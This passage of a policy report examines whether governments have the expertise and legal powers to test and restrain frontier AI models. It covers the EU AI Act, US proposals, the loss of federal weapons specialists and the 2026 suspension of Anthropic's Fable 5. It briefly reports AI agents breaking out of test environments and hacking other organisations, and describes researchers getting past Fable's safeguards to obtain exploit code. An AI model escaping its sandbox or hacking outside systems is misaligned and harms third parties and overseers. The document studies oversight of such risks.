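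But the September refusals weaken that last point, because the cooperation a law might damage was already unreliable. The timetable is also slow. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia and works by consensus, so even a successful summit would produce principles about a year from now, and any British law would come later. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start applying safeguards before the summit.

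In the meantime the government relies on persuasion and a cyber security bill. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluations. The bill covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, and would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. If someone used an AI model to plan an attack on a hospital, officials would learn of the attack, but the model's developer would not have to report anything it knew.

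### What the EU can now do

The EU offers the best evidence of what legal powers achieve, because its powers go further than those of Britain or the United States. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models (including by attacking their safeguards), reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The rules cover any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

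If the EU AI Office has doubts about a model, it can demand documents from the developer. If these don't settle the matter, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine companies that refuse access or supply misleading information.

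Under the Act, a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, even while officials are still reading about it. Officials can order a recall afterwards, but a recall is nearly useless once the weights are public, which is why the Commons committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap.

The Act also does not provide people who can judge a weapons test. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. One of the office's five units worked on safety, while others promoted research and the use of AI. If staff had been split evenly, the safety unit would have had fewer than 30 people to cover every kind of severe risk, and only some of them would have been scientists.

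The office buys much of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, divided into six lots, including one for CBRN risks and one for cyberattacks. The work includes modelling how an attack might happen, building tests and monitoring the risks over time. That sum would pay for about five laboratory trials like the one in Cambridge. Contractors can provide skills quickly, but few firms can do this work, and some of them also test models for the developers. The office still needs staff who can choose among the bids and notice if a contractor's test is poor.

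A scientific panel of independent experts also advises the office. The Commission's rules provide for up to 60 members, none of whom can have financial ties to the developers they assess. They help the office develop tests and classify models. The panel can also issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert can lead to an evaluation that busy officials might otherwise have postponed. But the members have other jobs, so they can't replace a full-time testing team.

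The first real test of the Commission's powers is still at an early stage. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including whether anyone in the EU had been affected. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' answers. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company.

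The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, since it exempts research and the hacks happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but lawyers dispute this, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. American drug law once had a similar weakness. While Kelsey was blocking the sale of thalidomide, its American distributor gave the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research, and some of their patients had children with birth defects. Congress tightened the rules on drug trials in 1962. If the lawyers are right about the AI Act, the Commission's powers would begin too late to cover a model that does damage before its release.

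The requests also concern hacking, which is the easiest domain to investigate because a break-in leaves computer records. The office would find it harder to investigate a dispute about whether a model helps novices with virology.

### American proposals

Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House in October 2026 to ask for a stronger federal role. They want CAISI to lead in developing measurable safety standards, including for the secure environments where companies test their models. CAISI and other federal technology centres would hire more specialists. CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories would become federal testing sites for hacking, biological and chemical threats, attacks on infrastructure and attempts by models to escape. Universities and qualified private evaluators could also take part. Johnson notes that companies and the auditors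 they select now do almost all the testing.

The letter's proposals would improve access for outside testers and widen the range of people who understand the models. Most of them concern capacity, though, and two senators can't force a developer to send its model to a federal site. The White House could pursue the hiring and the standards with existing funds, but compulsory access would almost certainly require a law.

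An older paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), recommended placing government auditors at companies whose systems have national-security implications, with privileged access to security-relevant information. It also recommended that officials interview employees regularly. In one of its scenarios, a company uses a powerful model to speed up its own research, and some employees fear that this endangers national security but don't know whom in government to tell. With an auditor on site, they could tell the auditor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since taken up part of the idea.

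Wasil and colleagues based the proposal on the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at American power plants since the late 1970s. Each plant normally has at least two. They can go almost anywhere without an escort, and plant staff are not allowed to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors must move to another site after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

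Such inspectors could watch how an AI company's staff use a model before release, when a European regulator may have no authority and a British one has none. They could see whether engineers had dropped an awkward test or managers had overruled a warning. Placing two inspectors at each of the six companies that signed the September accord would take only twelve people.

Those twelve would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. A reactor changes slowly, and its licence gives the inspector detailed conditions to check. An AI company may run thousands of experiments at once and mainly follows its own safety framework. Painter told Congress that AI systems now do much of the monitoring of other AI systems because people can't keep up. An inspector would therefore have to rely on software to review the records, and if the company supplied that software, the review would not be independent.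 The inspectors would also need a regulator to report to, because an inspector who discovers a dangerous model can do little if nobody in government has the power to restrict it.

### What happens when a regulator has powers but no experts

A regulator that can't judge a safety claim can still check that the developer has submitted one. It will tend to ask for longer documents, as in Dean Ball's hospital example. The developer hires people to write the documents, and the regulator needs staff to read them, but neither learns much about the model.

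At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. Some of them told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that statutory powers alone would not be enough and that they needed more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They were discussing human rights, where the harms are easier for a generalist to understand than those of a nerve agent. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* found that many regulators lack "resources, powers and technical AI expertise".

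The regulator may also come to depend on the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to certify an aircraft, but it approved the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the technical work to Boeing. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who carried out certification tasks. Its engineers did not fully understand the new flight-control software, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if it had to ask a developer's staff which tests mattered and what the results meant.

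The rest of the story supports the case for legal powers. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months while engineers revised the software. It acted later than most other countries' regulators, but Boeing had to obey. CAISI and UK AISI could not have forced a dangerous model out of use, however well they understood it.

The four powers also differ in how much expertise they need at the start. Rights to documents and incident reports can help a small office learn how companies test and where the tests fail. Compulsory access does the same for an office that already has a few good testers. Setting the required tests takes more skill, and deciding whether to ban a model permanently takes the most. A government that passed a law before it had enough experts could start with the information powers and add a power to impose short delays, perhaps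 of 30 days, when its testers or outside scientists raise a specific concern. For a biological risk, the delay would mainly give officials time to find someone who can assess the evidence.

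## Is weapons expertise moving from government to the AI companies?

Delaying a release helps only if the government can find a specialist to look at the evidence in the meantime. People who doubt that it can often say that weapons expertise is moving from government to the AI companies. That phrase combines three claims:

- Specialists are leaving government for AI companies.
- Government is losing specialists, whoever employs them next.
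- The companies' knowledge of weapons risks is growing faster than the government's.

The government can lose weapons experts without AI companies gaining them, as when an Army chemist retires early. Companies can also gain expertise without taking it from the government, for example if Anthropic hires a chemist from a university. The remedy depends on the cause. Better pay might stop people from leaving for a company, but it won't help if the government is dismissing them. Even a fully staffed agency won't know what a company has learned from its unreleased models unless the company shares it.

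To show that specialists are moving to AI companies, someone would have to list the people who left government, find out who employs them now and compare the result with earlier years. Federal figures usually don't include where people go after they leave. Even GAO's unusually detailed figures on the Energy Department's nuclear clean-up office leave this out. GAO reported that 409 people left the office in the 2025 financial year, 312 of them through deferred resignation, a government offer that let employees stop work and stay on the payroll for some months before leaving.

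Showing that government is losing specialists requires counts over time of people with the relevant knowledge, including contractors. Totals for the whole government are too broad. Government Executive (2026) cites an official estimate that around 317,000 federal workers left in 2025, but most of them had nothing to do with weapons. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reports that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12% from 2024 to 2025, compared with 8% over the whole period from 1998 to 2024. This figure is more relevant, but it covers geologists and weather scientists as well as chemists and physicists.

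The claim that companies are learning faster is the hardest to test. One could give company and government experts the same AI-generated answers about weapons every year and see who caught more errors. No such comparison appears to be public, so the evidence is indirect.

| Domain | Are specialists leaving for AI companies? | Is government losing specialists? | Are companies learning faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
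| Biology | Not measured | Yes, among White House advisers; unclear among laboratory scientists | Probably, about what models can do |
| Chemical | Not measured | Yes, at Homeland Security; unclear in the Army | Possibly, from a low base |
| Nuclear | Not measured | Some federal overseers; no sign of an exodus from the laboratories | No, for weapon design |
| Cyber | A few known cases, but no count | Yes, at CISA; the NSA's numbers are secret | Very likely, compared with civilian agencies |

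### Biology: the White House loses its advisers

The fullest account of the losses in biology is a Washington Post investigation from August 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. By the end of President Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, who coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave scientific advice to senior officials. The team shrank quickly after President Trump returned to office, and three former officials said that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. Those covering it instead included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organisation RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor.

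The White House also removed everyone from its Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress had created to lead the response to a major outbreak. It revived the office in the spring of 2026, when Ebola was spreading in Africa. The administration closed a health-security unit at the National Security Council, and reorganisations broke up the parts of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that handled biological threats.

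The former officials spoke anonymously, and people tend to see their former jobs as important. But three of the four had worked for both presidents, and the White House defended its policies without answering the Post's questions about staffing. An official said that the administration had been developing policy on AI and biology for more than a year, and that the Biden-era policy it was strengthening had been inadequate and technically limited despite all the staff who had worked on it.

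This is a reasonable warning against judging a government by its headcount, but it would be more convincing if the new policy existed. The Biden-era policy was designed to make companies screen customers who order genetic material that could go into a biological weapon. Trump told officials to revise it by August 2025, and a year later they had not done so.

The people who left were mostly advisers, so their departure affects how the government uses evidence more than how it tests models. Such an adviser could have read the Cambridge laboratory trial and told the president's staff that it did not rule out a doubling of the risk. Federal virologists could still grade a model's answers, but someone at the White House has to know to ask for such a test and be able to interpret the result. The Post's sources described the loss of these advisers but gave no count of federal virologists.

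Biosecurity spending has shrunk much less than the White House team has. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security think tank, found that this spending peaked across several departments in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration had proposed further cuts. The council also complained that cuts and reorganisations had eliminated important programmes and made the budget harder to follow. A specialised programme could therefore have lost much of its funding even though the total fell only slightly.

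Some of this is now reversing. The Post mentions a new White House initiative on biological risks involving its cyber office and a senior health official. A former health official who led the first Trump administration's coronavirus vaccine programme is helping the Pentagon apply AI to biological defence.

Homeland Security's science directorate plans large investments in biosurveillance, which means watching for signs of an outbreak or attack, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*. The directorate wants more testing sites, partnerships with industry and new internal roles to lead the work. But its staff fell from 537 in September 2024 to 402 in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The administration's 2027 budget request would fund only 408 posts, so outside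 partners would probably do much of the new work.

### Chemical weapons: the end of an office

Until April 2026, Homeland Security had an Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction, which Mary Ellen Callahan led under President Biden. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and combined intelligence, detection technology and help for state and local authorities. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* puts its size at just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors.

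The office's decline began under Biden. Congress had created it in 2018 for five years, so it was due to expire in late 2023. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023) describes the administration's campaign to save it and an "emotionally fraught" staff meeting that Callahan held. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, held up the renewal, and the office's legal authority lapsed that December. The office stayed open, but Federal News Network reported that it lost 24 people, about a tenth of its staff, between October 2023 and February 2024, and that Callahan told Congress the threat of closure had created great uncertainty. The government was losing weapons specialists a year before the 2025 cuts because Congress had failed to pass a routine extension.

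The second Trump administration then tried to close the office. In February 2025 a member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting team, began targeting the office's programme for detecting biological attacks, according to a timeline in *Agency Breakdown Department of Homeland Security DHS* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of the administration. That April Callahan, who had left government by then, argued against closure in The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, which opens with a scenario of a drone swarm spraying a chemical over a full stadium.

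The office had 223 federal employees in September 2024, 200 a year later and 137 in March 2026. Congress dissolved it on 30 April 2026, in the law that funded the department for the year. The 39% fall came before that law, so the transfers the law ordered cannot explain it.

The work itself mostly survived. The table groups the transfers that the Congressional Research Service lists.

| Work of the former office | New home | Funding for 2026 |
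|---|---|---|
| Assessing CBRN risks, planning how to detect them, and running the national biosurveillance centre | Office of the Secretary of Homeland Security | $57 million |
| Large radiation detectors | Customs and Border Protection | $40 million |
| Training, biological support, a programme to protect cities, and general support | Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | $217 million |
| Research, forensics and new detectors | Science and Technology Directorate | $54 million |
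| Portable detectors | Four agencies, including the Coast Guard | $6 million |

These sums total about $374 million, about 9% less than the $409 million for the whole office in 2025. The fall in staff was much larger.

In *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), Patrick Coyle, who writes a specialist blog on chemical plant security, thinks some of the transfers make sense, such as moving the radiation detectors to the border agency and the training to FEMA, since FEMA already runs much of the department's training. But Coyle worries that the civil-service coordinator who will oversee what is left of the office will have much less influence in the department than the assistant secretary who ran it.

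The $57 million for risk assessment and biosurveillance matters most for AI testing because it funds the analysts who could judge whether a chemical attack plan written with a model is realistic. They may have to move again, because the administration's 2027 budget request, released shortly before Congress dissolved the office, would put most of the office's work into a new office inside CISA, which has also shrunk.

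The Homeland Security office mainly detected and prepared for attacks. Much of the government's deeper knowledge of chemical weapons is in the Army's defence laboratories at Edgewood, Maryland, and the Homeland Security figures don't cover the chemists there. So none of this shows that the government has lost its knowledge of how nerve agents work.

### Nuclear weapons: people can leave, but the secrets can't

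GAO counted about 1,800 federal employees at the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, in May 2024, overseeing more than 55,000 contractor employees. The contractors design, build and maintain the weapons, so any count of nuclear specialists has to include them.

In February 2025, the administration dismissed more than 300 of the 1,800 federal staff, including everyone on probation, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawmakers overseeing DOE labs cite security concerns with mass firings*. About 100 of them worked at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart warheads. The agency withdrew most of the dismissals within days. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later told senators that the dismissals were a mistake and "100% my fault". In a transcript from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly, Wright says he thought the people on the list were new hires in training, but some had been at the department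 for 15 years and had just started a new role.

The agency still lost people, and its administrator, Brandon Williams, told Congress in April 2026 that it planned to hire about 100 federal employees to rebuild (ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Williams* (2026)). That number gives a rough idea of the gap, though Williams may not intend to fill all of it. The budget is less informative because it shows how many people the agency could pay, and that number rose through a year in which the agency was losing staff. The Department of Energy (2025) lists the equivalent of 1,892 full-time federal staff for 2024 and 1,995 for 2025, and it requested 2,003 for 2026.

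Meanwhile, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) reports that the contractor workforce grew to about 59,000. Many of these people build facilities or make parts, so the total could have risen even if the number of weapon designers fell. NNSA itself may be unsure, because GAO found that it had not fully assessed how many scientists and engineers it will need over the next 20 years. Still, an exodus seems unlikely when the workforce is growing. The 409 departures from the Energy Department's clean-up office aren't evidence of one, because that office deals with contaminated sites and does not design weapons.

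Even if a designer did leave for an AI company, most of the useful knowledge would stay behind. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so its scientists judge whether a weapon works by combining the records of old tests with supercomputer models and new experiments, including some that squeeze plutonium with explosives but stop short of a chain reaction. The records and machines are at eight government-owned sites. A physicist who leaves can't take the records and may not discuss secret designs with colleagues who lack clearances. The company would gain a good physicist with a general sense of which questions are dangerous, but it would still need NNSA to check the answers, as Anthropic did for its nuclear classifier.

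Retirement threatens this knowledge more than recruitment by AI companies does. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last American test is now 64. When the last of that generation retires, the laboratories will have nobody who has compared a prediction with a real explosion, and the AI companies will not have gained that expertise.

### Cyber: large losses in plain view

CISA has the best-documented losses. The Congressional Research Service took the figures below from federal personnel data. The table includes the immigration enforcement agency for contrast.

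| Part of Homeland Security | September 2024 | September 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | 3,395 | 3,178 | 2,285 | −33% |
| Weapons-of-mass-destruction office | 223 | 200 | 137 | −39% |
| Science and Technology Directorate | 537 | 519 | 402 | −25% |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | 20,606 | 22,799 | 30,102 | +46% |
| Whole department (civilians) | 227,566 | 230,497 | 227,846 | +0.1% |

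CISA lost 1,110 people in 18 months, 893 of them in the last six. Many of those 893 had probably decided to leave earlier, because deferred resignation often kept people on the payroll until at least the end of September 2025.

The department as a whole ended the period almost exactly as large as it began, but its technical offices shrank while it expanded immigration enforcement. This shift seems to explain the losses better than competition from AI companies does. The Revolving Door Project lists about 130 dismissals at CISA in one day in February 2025. That October the department was moving hundreds of employees, including CISA staff who wrote cyber guidance, to support the president's deportation campaign, and said it would dismiss those who refused (Whittaker (2025), in *Homeland Security reassigns ‘hundreds’ of CISA cyber staffers*). Even an accurate headcount would miss part of the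 loss, because cyber specialists reassigned to deportation work are still federal employees.

Congress and the administration have since tried to repair some of the damage. In January 2026 the House Appropriations Committee announced $20 million to hire for critical posts at CISA, with the threat from China in mind. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* that by June the agency was preparing to recruit more widely. The 2027 budget request would pay for 2,865 posts, which is 580 more than the number of people CISA had in March but 867 fewer than the posts it had funded in 2025. If Congress agrees, the agency will recover about half of what it lost.

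The NSA does not publish its staff numbers, so outsiders can't say whether it has more or fewer specialists than in 2024. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in May 2025 that the agency planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian posts. But the NSA's work on breaking into foreign systems gives its staff practice that civilian agencies can't offer.

CISA's main role is to get flaws fixed, so the losses that outsiders can measure have more clearly weakened the government's ability to respond to a dangerous model than its ability to recognise one.

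### Who the companies are hiring

In January 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both advertising for weapons specialists. Konrad (2026) describes the two posts in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* Anthropic's, which Sofi describes, required experience, a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a similar field, and knowledge of how explosives can spread radioactive material. OpenAI wanted a research lead for chemical and biological risk who would make the final technical decisions in that area. Google DeepMind had advertised for a biosecurity researcher more than a year earlier. In March, Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) relayed a BBC report about the posts.

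A company's advertisement for a specialist doesn't show where the specialist will come from. The successful applicant might be a university chemist, an engineer from an explosives manufacturer or a former British official. Konrad notes that the AI companies already employ former government agents and counter-terrorism experts, but doesn't name any or say how many there are.

Most of the known moves are by senior people. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security at Biden's National Security Council, went to Anthropic to lead its national-security policy work. Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, also joined Anthropic. Nakasone knows about cyber operations, but a board seat is part-time. Chhabra and Kelly are policy experts and do not design or grade weapons tests.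 There is no comparable list of virologists, nerve-agent chemists or bomb designers who have left federal service for an AI company.

Recruitment by AI companies is also unlikely to have caused the losses. CISA and the weapons-of-mass-destruction office together lost almost 1,200 people in 18 months, while reporters found five or fewer weapons posts advertised at the leading AI companies. Even if the companies employed ten times that many such specialists and had hired all of them from these two offices, those hires would account for less than 5% of the decline. The record shows cuts, dismissals and reorganisation, but no measured flow of people from government to the companies.

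Even a small flow of specialists from government to AI companies could do harm. If only twenty people in government could judge a new route to a nerve agent, losing five would remove a quarter of that expertise but barely change the personnel statistics. GAO could find out fairly easily whether this is happening by asking a few key offices where their departed specialists now work.

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that nearly 70% of new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. This trend helps to explain why governments struggle to find people who can get the best out of a model in a test. People sometimes cite it as proof of a brain drain, but it doesn't show where weapons experts work. Most of these graduates were starting their careers and had no government job to leave, and "industry" includes banks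 and carmakers as well as frontier developers. Most importantly, a doctorate in AI involves learning how to build and study models, and students can complete one without learning anything about weapons.

### Whose knowledge is growing faster?

Companies can learn a lot about weapons risks without hiring anyone from the government, because they can study their own models. For example, by the summer of 2025 OpenAI's researchers had concluded that its models were close to the company's "High" threshold in biology. OpenAI briefed the administration and in July invited more than 50 government experts to its San Francisco headquarters to discuss how its systems could help with biological defence, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer. More recently it has briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and it is trying to give officials Rosalind, a version of its model for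 biological defence.

The summit is evidence that government still had some expertise after six months of cuts, since it had at least 50 people worth inviting. But those officials needed OpenAI to tell them how close its models were to the threshold, and would have needed this even if the White House had kept all 30 of its biosecurity staff. In biology, the companies are probably learning faster than government about what models can do. There is much less reason to think they are catching up on how real attackers behave, or on the results of secret defence research.

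It is harder to tell whether chemical-weapons expertise is moving to the companies. A company that hires its first chemical-weapons specialist improves a lot, but the Army has been studying these agents for a century. The companies may be learning faster and still know far less. They also seem to have started with an easier part of the problem, deciding what a model should refuse to say. Judging whether a particular recipe would work takes experience that few people outside government laboratories can lawfully get.

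For nuclear weapon design, the claim is wrong, because the secrecy laws keep companies from building up such knowledge on their own.

The claim that weapons expertise is moving from government to the AI companies is most convincing for cyber, the easiest domain to test. A developer can see which attacks work and use the results to improve the next model, while CISA has been losing people. The NSA may be keeping up, but most of the officials and companies that need to know what it has learned are not cleared to hear it.

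## How the US government handled Claude Mythos in 2026

Cybersecurity was also the field in which American officials first had to decide how to handle a particular dangerous model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security, and another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. The model also found several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and combined them without human help to take full control of a machine. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that the model turned flaws in the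 Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks.

Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Some of them had already been using it for several weeks. The company had tested the model, judged the danger and chosen who got access. It was also talking to American officials, but named no government agency among its launch partners. The maintainers of the affected software confirmed and fixed the flaws described above, so the public had some evidence of the danger beyond the company's word.

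### April: a hurried response

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the US government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. Within days, the White House set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, largely because officials feared attacks on the financial system.

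Agencies' access to the model depended little on how much they needed it. By 21 April CAISI was reportedly testing it and the NSA was using it, although the NSA's parent department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Treasury was still negotiating for access. CISA, which had to advise banks and power companies about the model, had no access to it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though an Anthropic official said the company had briefed the agency on what the model could do. CISA's acting head told lawmakers that month that the agency's resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA had delayed its access.

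CISA got full access to Mythos in June, about two months after the announcement. Officials had discussed having the agency use the model to coordinate scans of federal networks, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). But a week after CISA got access, the White House cyber office had not set clear rules for using the model, according to a US official in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

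### June: Fable 5 goes on sale and disappears

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only trusted partners could use it.

Before Fable's launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers joined Anthropic in attacking the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that it had received explicit approval. These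 claims differ, especially since the president's order of 2 June had made government review voluntary.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got past some of Fable's safeguards and told the company. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. Nolan reports that Jassy also said he was worried about other companies' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

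On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign citizen could use either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone that night.

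Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

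Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit, even Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Dozens of other practitioners called the controls misguided, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

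Amazon's examples gave an attacker almost no uplift beyond what other models already provided, but someone might have been able to push the same trick further and reach abilities that only Fable had. A government tester could have checked both points fairly quickly by running Amazon's prompts on rival models and then trying harder prompts on Fable. Accounts of that Friday describe hours of phone calls but don't mention such a test.

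The administration defended the export controls mostly by criticizing Anthropic's conduct. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to act and that officials imposed the controls reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). Sacks had often clashed with the company, and a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem.

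Officials had one complaint that fitted an export rule better. The White House said that a few weeks earlier it had threatened Anthropic with controls after learning that a foreign organisation tied to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic's side says the customer was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic withdrew access without needing to be threatened.

### Was using the model an export?

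Lutnick had no AI-specific power to stop a release, so he used export law. He used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited both a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a regulation meant to keep American goods from foreign military intelligence services.

The regulation covers certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign citizens everywhere. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

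A more basic problem is that someone who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers but never the model itself. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the department's likely reply, which is that access to a model may eventually give away much of its technology. A rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (a process called distillation). The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the same rules exempt compiled programs from the controls on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct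 the original code from a compiled program. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that provides a fair process "grounded in technical facts". This raises the question of what technical facts officials had.

### What the government's testers knew

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed there had been no interagency review and said that none was required. A normal licence application would have gone to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done that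 evaluation, he said that was CAISI's job.

In Kessler's account, the system worked roughly as intended, but Transformer's account differs. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but the tests apparently had little influence. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. Seven officials reportedly took part in the first discussions, including Bessent, Lutnick and Kessler, but not Fall. His technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials took place the following Monday, three days after the letter.

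Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary doesn't give the date of the tests. CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong and still warned that the model behind them was too dangerous to sell abroad, in which case Kessler may be right. Outsiders can't check, because days after the June order officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*).

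### The reversal, and a delay for OpenAI

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5, so the more dangerous version came back first. This was reasonable because the government knew who the users would be, namely American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable came back on 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the controls.

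Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to major models and their safeguards, computing power for tests, and staff to work alongside official evaluators. Those promises may be more valuable than the filter, since attackers could still use other models to do what the filter blocked. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

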